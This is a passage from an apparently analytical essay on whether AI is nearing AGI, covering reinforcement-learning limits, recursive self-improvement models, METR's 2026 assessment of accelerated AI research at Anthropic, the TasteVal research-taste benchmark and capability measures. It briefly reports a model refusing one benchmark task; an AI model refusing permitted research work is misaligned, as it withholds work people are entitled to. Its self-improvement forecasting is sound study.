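Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. An LLM gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it would eventually print almost any proof, but nobody would say that it can therefore prove everything. On a long task, even modest gains in reliability have very large effects. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half of the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is only 0.02%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time, even though it could already do every step some of the time before training.

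High pass@k is also useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt. A program can do this for code or a formal proof. For a business plan, 255 bad answers and one good one may be less useful than a single mediocre answer, and success would depend mostly on Chang's verification level.

The finding of Yue and colleagues supports the model sense of the substrate claim but weakens the method sense. If text prediction has already put the abilities into a model, reinforcement learning would have a ceiling, and Demski would have less reason to expect it to carry models far beyond human writing. *ProRL* and the experiment on combined operations support the method sense. These studies used far smaller models than the leading ones, and much less training, so none of them establishes where the ceiling is for a model like Astra.

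Evidence from 2026 about larger models is less direct. In January, Chollet and colleagues judged that reasoning models could reliably automate a task if the training text covered the relevant knowledge and there was a way to check the results. They thought that AI reasoning was tied to knowledge in a way that human reasoning isn't, and that separating reasoning from knowledge would require new ideas.

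Claude Opus 5's results in July partly fit that view. ARC Prize attributed its 30.2% score to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds that Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public, so reinforcement learning on similar puzzles may have helped. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one game with familiar mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Training had apparently added a skill that didn't carry over well even to similar games.

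Astra's near-perfect score two months later shows that the weakness on ARC-AGI-3 was temporary, but it doesn't show whether models have become better at unfamiliar combinations in general. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a player to invent new ideas rather than apply known ones.

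## Can AI that falls short of AGI build what is missing?

A model that can't form new ideas may still help people find them, so the automated-research argument doesn't need today's models to be the substrate of AGI. But for the argument to hold, the models' help has to keep growing as the remaining problems get harder, and apply to the problems that must be solved to get from today's AI to AGI.

### Better tools and harder ideas

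AI research can speed up further research because better AI systems are better research assistants. It can also make further progress harder, because researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. A simple model shows when each effect is stronger.

Let progress mean algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the improvement in training a model to GPT-2's level at a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a doubling about every nine months. Suppose that after each doubling, better AI multiplies the output of research by x, but the next doubling takes y times as much research. Then

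time for the next doubling = time for the last one × y/x.

Progress accelerates if x is greater than y and slows if x is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that y is 1.5.

| Doubling | No help from AI (x = 1) | Some help (x = 1.2) | More help (x = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 18 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Third | 27 months | 19 months | 7 months |
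| Fourth | 41 months | 23 months | 5 months |
| All four | 98 months | 69 months | 33 months |

With x = 1.2, AI saves more than two years and becomes more useful with every doubling, yet progress keeps slowing down. With x = 2, infinitely many doublings would take only 48 months in total. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this case, in which ability becomes infinite in a finite time. No real system could reach that point, because x and y would change or something would run out.

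They express the condition for acceleration in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if

a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on the rate of further improvement, excluding any help from AI, b is the effect of AI's ability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on AI's ability. In the table, a is 0.42. When x is 1.2, b × c is 0.26, so the total, a + b × c, is 0.68. When x is 2, b × c is 1 and the total is 1.42.

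In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a is well below 1, and steady growth has required more and more research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still accelerate if more people work in parallel and share their methods and results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue with a fixed number of researchers and chips. A company whose progress accelerates while it hires people and buys chips may not meet this condition.

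They also estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate a gain of 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, so the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, though the gain seemed to be rising.

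#### Why full automation might not be enough

A machine able to design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it unquestionably would. Even in a laboratory with no human staff, progress would slow if each improvement raised the difficulty of the next by more than it raised the machines' ability.

An acceleration can also end early. Suppose that training a model has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it a thousand times cheaper reduces the total only to about $50 million. AI can't cut the total by more than half until it also improves the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that ends this way a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where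 results are cheap to check, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test.

They also distinguish narrow ability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad ability, which helps with other valuable work. AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work, and this acceleration might sustain itself without ever leading to AGI.

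Better AI can also accelerate progress by earning revenue that buys more chips. According to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 it covers. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. As Anthropic's share rises, total revenue grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases.

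### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI already helps comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. On 5 November 2026 it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what they had access to, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build better AI.)

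METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

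METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and AI raised this to 2 times. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

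So far, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers instead of working alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. If a doubling is possible while people still do the most important work, showing that AI can't replace them isn't enough to refute the automated-research argument.

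#### Why employees report much larger gains

In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its employees do.

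A 12-fold gain for employees can amount to a doubling for the company. If the gain applies to 55% of a project's time, and the rest goes on things like waiting for training runs, the project takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of its original time.

Anthropic's code output also needs interpretation. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued in July that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. In its May survey of AI usage, METR (2026) found a typical self-reported speed-up of 3 times but a gain in the value of the work of only 1.4 to 2 times. People can do a task much faster without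 producing much more value, especially if they would otherwise have skipped the task.

#### How far to trust the doubling

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. He accepted that withholding it makes METR's work harder to check. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Staff at both organisations were also unsure how to combine the evidence.

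The result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. Anthropic published an earlier estimate of 1.7 times with Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's was higher because it included newer internal models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR also contradicted Anthropic in a companion review, finding that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration at the time.

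METR gives reasons it may be too high or too low. The index consists mainly of tasks with easily verified results, so progress on other work may have accelerated less. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and METR warns in its summary (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

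Reasoning models may instead explain at least part of the acceleration across the industry. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures since 2023, seemingly because reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others. METR's earlier period runs from before o1 to a time when reasoning models were common, so some of Anthropic's acceleration may come from the switch to them. That switch can raise the growth rate even if AI does none of the research. But METR examined Anthropic's internal records and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, so the switch is a more plausible explanation for late 2025 than for October 2026.

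A doubling also doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. In the simple model, AI could double the speed of research once, and research could then gradually slow down again as ideas became harder to find. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

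### Can models choose good experiments?

If AI can write code but not decide what to test, human judgement will limit the speed of research. Researchers call this judgement "research taste", meaning skill in choosing experiments and interpreting their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it separately from coding ability.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It reads a problem and describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The researcher keeps designing new experiments until it has used 40 hours of computation on a single Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use. In it, the researcher has 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose the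 500 million that will best train a small model to predict well-written text.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and budget but could not ask an AI for advice on the experiments. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. If the expert who made that attempt used 20 hours of computation to reach a certain score and a model used 10, the model counts as twice as efficient.

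By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven gave nearly the same result. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computation they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Part of the difference may come from how scores rise during an attempt. If an expert's score hardly improves in the last 20 hours, a model that improves slightly may reach the same score in half the time. The three-month figure therefore reflects how soon models get a good result more than how good their results can become.

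#### What the fixed coding agent leaves untested

Because every researcher uses the same coding agent, a high score doesn't show that a model could write and debug the experiments itself. To test how much this division of labour mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its efficiency was 0.80 times the experts', close to the 0.84 it got when it was only the researcher, so the division doesn't seem to have distorted that model's score.

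The tasks also leave out other parts of research. The model doesn't choose the problem, and it has one chip instead of a data centre, where hundreds of experiments can run at the same time. It can also see a reliable score after each attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks to remove this help. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The human experts did not attempt this version, and might have done worse too.

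Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake random variation for progress. It was still reasonably efficient overall, probably because it had many other useful ideas to try.

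To gauge how original those ideas were, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 final submissions into four groups: adjusting a known recipe, combining known parts, changing the structure of a known part, and inventing a new one. None contained an invention, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. This is not clear support for Benson-Tilsen, because the human experts invented nothing either. They combined known parts in 72% of their submissions, adjusted a known recipe in 20% and changed a part in 8%. A short project with a clear score gives even talented people little reason to invent something, so *TasteVal* doesn't show whether models could do so when a problem required it.

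### How forecasters responded

Research taste strongly affects the forecast in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. With the figures Kokotajlo used in August 2026, the model produced a median date of mid-2030 for artificial superintelligence and a 46% chance of it arriving before 2030. In 51% of the simulations, improvements in taste alone were enough to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last.

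Kokotajlo assumed that taste doubled with about every 8 points on the Epoch index. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their own result, 4.6 points, the median date moved to late 2028, the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose to 69%, and the share of simulations with a self-accelerating improvement in taste rose to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments, and that results from one chip apply to an entire company.

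They also added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, which had omitted it. If AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people, the acceleration would sustain itself for most plausible values of the return to better researchers, which is uncertain. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the acceleration would sustain itself only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. A modest remaining need for people can therefore determine whether the acceleration continues.

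METR's assessment surprised many people, including some at METR. By Mowshowitz's account, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz changed his expectations only slightly, because he had already believed what the companies' staff were saying. But he noted that the finding put events several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario for rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

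The assessment, the index behind it and Todd's extrapolation all rely on data from Anthropic, and a mistake about what the index measures would affect all three. *TasteVal* is more independent, since its tasks and human experts come from outside the company.

#### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he said he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, and he expected similar progress in AI development.

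The comparison fits parts of the work. Making a program run faster on a chip resembles proving a theorem, because a computer can quickly confirm success and a model can try thousands of times. A new learning method is harder to test, because its advantage may appear only in a very large training run. Such a run costs far more than checking a proof, and a company can't repeat it thousands of times. If computing power limits the number of tests, good taste becomes more valuable, which is one reason the *TasteVal* result matters. But the models were less efficient when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, which suggests that progress may be slower in the parts of AI research that least resemble mathematics.

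Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected slower change, gave a longer timeline in a debate that Patel published two weeks later. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. So even someone whose median is 14 years away gives the fast outcome a substantial probability.

### What if the next ideas are much harder?

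The writer and computer scientist Ramez Naam argued in the 2010s that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably much more than twice as hard. If so, doubling the designers' intelligence would not be enough to keep up the pace. In the simple model, this means y may be greater than x.

An advocate can reply that a model with twice the score on some index may be far more than twice as useful. For example, a slightly more reliable agent may finish a long experiment that earlier agents always spoiled at some point. A company can also run thousands of copies. Neither argument settles the matter, because x and y both have to be measured. The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues favoured Naam in September. METR's evidence from the following weeks somewhat favours the advocates, because diminishing returns had not prevented a large acceleration at Anthropic. But that evidence covers only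 about a year, and bottlenecks that take longer to appear, such as the rising cost of data centres, could still make Naam right.

### Faster work on the wrong problem

Benson-Tilsen can accept METR's findings and still expect AGI to be far away. If higher benchmark scores don't make systems much more original, AI that doubles developers' speed will help them reach those scores sooner but won't help them find the missing ideas. METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, which don't include finding an unknown idea.

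But people looking for something new can use the same tools. A researcher at Sutton and Javed's company can have Claude program an experiment on continual learning, just as a researcher at Anthropic can have it program one on LLMs. If finding new ideas is slow partly because testing them takes work, AI should speed up the testing, even if it never proposes a good idea itself.

We can illustrate how much this could matter by multiplying the rate of discovery in the earlier Erlang calculation, which had one to four ideas missing and one found per decade. The results are as follows.

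| Speed-up in finding the missing ideas | Chance of having them all within 5 years |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 1.3 times | 16% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 3 times | 37% |

The speed-ups match METR's range, but METR measured progress on an index, not the discovery of fundamental ideas. If such ideas depend on a few deep thinkers, as Benson-Tilsen believes, most of the delay remains despite faster coding, and the first row is close to correct. Even the second-to-last row, which assumes that the doubling applies in full, gives only a one-in-four chance of success within five years.

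Demski's view requires less from AI, because he thinks the next advances may be about as large as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which combined an existing learning method with an already trained LLM. Models in *TasteVal* combined known parts in most of their more efficient runs. If AGI is a few such combinations away, the models may already have the right kind of skill to help find them. But if AGI requires a concept that nobody has formed yet, neither the doubling at Anthropic nor the models' efficiency in *TasteVal* is much evidence that AI can supply it.

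## What do the capability indicators measure, and what do they show?

The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is in how fast an index of test scores rises, so its importance for AGI depends on how those tests relate to general intelligence. Forecasters use several such indicators. A few include a score that their designers call AGI, but most only compare new models with older ones.

### Turning a definition into a score

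In 2023, a group at Google DeepMind proposed six "levels of AGI", from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (AI that outperforms every human). The levels between them are emerging, competent, expert and virtuoso, and the last three require a system to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. The group graded narrow and general systems separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the group's table that rates the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as virtuoso narrow systems. The group placed ChatGPT on the lowest general level, "emerging AGI".

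The levels came without a set of tests, so people who accepted the definitions could still disagree about which level a model had reached. Google researchers returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which provides a basis for measurement by listing the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

By then, Hendrycks and colleagues had produced a score in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that at least matches an educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They chose which abilities to test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of intelligence tests. The score gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities, so 100% is AGI.

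| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Storage means keeping new information for later sessions, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 could do it. Retrieval includes recalling facts without making them up, and GPT-5 did no better at it than GPT-4.

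Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from psychology, so nobody can drop an ability just because a particular model lacks it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength but notes that the definition leaves out autonomy and does not require a system to cope with new conditions. The definition also does not specify whether a model may rely on prompting. This matters for the models of 2026 because a harness that keeps notes might earn a model points for memory storage while its weights stay fixed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the list also omits six physical or sensory abilities that are in the original theory, including smell, touch and movement. A high score would therefore not answer LeCun's objection about the physical world.

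*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Someone who remembers nothing from one day to the next can't make up for it by being good at algebra. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 then scores 0%, because its storage score is zero. If that score rose to 1 point out of 10, the geometric mean would jump to 49%, while the ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%. Neither increase is a believable measure of how much closer to AGI the model would be.

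A simple projection has the same weakness. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so at that pace the total would reach 100% in early 2029. But the storage score did not rise over that period, and a model that scores zero on storage cannot total more than 90%.

GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing support the substrate claim in the model sense for those abilities. Its score of zero for storage counts against the claim in the model sense for that ability. The score would also count against the claim in the method sense if developers tried hard to raise it with known training procedures and failed.

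### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon is the indicator that appears most often in forecasts of AGI. METR has over a hundred tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt them and takes an average of the successful times. Each model then gets six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

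chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs for the task. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is one example. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures give a b of about 0.58. With that value, the curve predicts a success rate of 43% on tasks that take a person eight hours, 95% on two-minute tasks, and 99% only on tasks of about seven seconds.

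The seven-second figure is unreliable because it depends on the far end of a curve, where there are few data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon reliably would require many more tasks, most of them very short. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed similar trends.

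A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a user who learns which tasks suit the model can rely on it for those tasks much more than the 50% suggests, but retrying won't help much with tasks that don't suit it.

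Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

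#### Running out of long tasks

By spring 2026, METR's tests were too easy to measure the best models precisely. Understanding AI reported in April that METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need many tasks that the model fails, and few were left. According to METR (2026), people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

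In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responds to the alarm over Mythos by arguing that it had exhausted the tests only at a 50% success rate and still had plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. He also objects that a graph that accepts 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. This is a fair criticism of what people read into the graph, but it is less persuasive against the trend, since the 80% horizon has been growing too.

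The tasks are also cleaner than most work, in ways that METR itself lists and Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A program must be able to score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire, not an experienced employee, could do in two hours. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong. A model that can fix software bugs that would take a person two working days has an ability no model had in 2023, even if most jobs require other things too.

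*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

A model's horizon is evidence about the model sense, but only for work like METR's tasks. The horizon's growth over several years is evidence for the method sense, because developers achieved it mostly by refining and scaling procedures they already had. The exception is training models to reason at length, which probably would not have been on a list of known methods at the start of 2024.

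### Putting different tests on one scale

Most tests are useful for only a few years. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to physics, appeared in 2020. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, scores then stopped rising because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Comparing GPT-2 with a 2026 model therefore requires combining an easy test with harder ones.

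Epoch AI does this for its Capabilities Index with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability A and each test a difficulty D, and

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))),

where s describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores.

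Suppose s is 1 for two tests. An old model gets 50% on the easy test, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, and we can call both zero. A newer model gets 88% on the easy test, so its ability is 2. It gets only 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must be 4. The newest model gets 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 4. The oldest and newest models never took the same test, but we can compare them because the middle model took both. Nobody therefore has to run every model on every test, an advantage that *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions in its notes.

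Like the zero in this example, Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, is less than a point behind Claude Fable 5. Differences between scores are meaningful, but a score of 160 does not represent twice the capability of a score of 80, and no score corresponds to AGI.

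The index is most useful for measuring changes in pace. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before, and that the change came in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

This acceleration is evidence that AI research can still find large improvements. It is also moderate evidence for the method sense, if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks counts as a known method. But most of the tests in the index are easy to score, so a rising index is little evidence of originality.

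### Perplexity, a yardstick for the "intelligence substrate"

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring something more basic than test scores. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he calls the trained predictor the "intelligence substrate" and describes prompting and later training, including reinforcement learning, as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" it already has. This is close to the model sense of the substrate claim, though he expects future predictors to have abilities that today's lack.

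Log-perplexity is the average penalty per token that a network gets when it predicts text that developers kept out of its training. Perplexity is e raised to that average. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. On average, it was as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, or 2.5 options. A later model reached about 0.76, or 2.1 options, and began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI gave it.

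The differences look small because they are per token. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.76 adds up to 230, so the later model assigns the actual passage a probability about e^230, or 10^100, times higher than GPT-3.5 did. To do that, it must have learned a great deal about whatever produced the text. The text here was OpenAI's own computer code, which Pachocki chose because the company relies most on the numbers measured on that code.

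Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Nobody knew in advance that fluent conversation would appear near 0.99 or mathematical discoveries near 0.76. So perplexity can show that a predictor has improved, but people have to find out separately what it can now do.

#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses everything models gain at that stage. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The second column below is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and the third is Anthropic's version of the Epoch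 index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but they are 22 points apart on the index, nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Epoch's own scale. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, text-prediction loss barely changed while scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

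Loss and index scores can't show whether reinforcement learning drew out abilities that GPT-4o already had, as Pachocki's view implies, or taught the later models something new. Repeated sampling could help answer this, as it did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. If GPT-4o almost never solves a problem in thousands of attempts and o3 usually does, then "drawing out" is a poor description of what reinforcement learning did.

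Pretraining and the training that follows it have also driven progress at different times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. The loss then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Perplexity therefore did not capture the progress of 2024 and 2025, but its fall in 2026 would have surprised a forecaster who had dismissed pretraining.

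Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2024 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the computers of 2024 could have done the arithmetic to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models if people had known how. This is unusually direct evidence for the hardware sense, though for models that fall short of AGI.

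#### Comparing companies

Different companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score even if the predictions are equally good. Suppose a model's penalties add up to 900 on a passage of 1,000 tokens, for a log-perplexity of 0.90. If another company's tokens are longer and the same passage has only 900, an equally good model gets the same total but a log-perplexity of 1.00. Companies also test on different data. Microsoft's AI chief made this objection too, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and thinks companies can find a way to compare their models if they agree to be open about them.

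Loss also has a lower limit that no model can pass, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that limit is. If it were 0.60, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59% of the avoidable loss; if it were 0.30, only 33%. An AGI would not have to reach the limit, since its predictions could be far from perfect, as people's are.

### Realistic work

Tests of real jobs avoid some of these difficulties because a job already has a standard that people must meet. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, measures the company's own research work. It estimates how often coding agents completed tasks on their own, grouped by how long a person would have needed. The first two rows of the table give its figures. The last two rows come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those figures, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours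 long, the geometric midpoints of the two time ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
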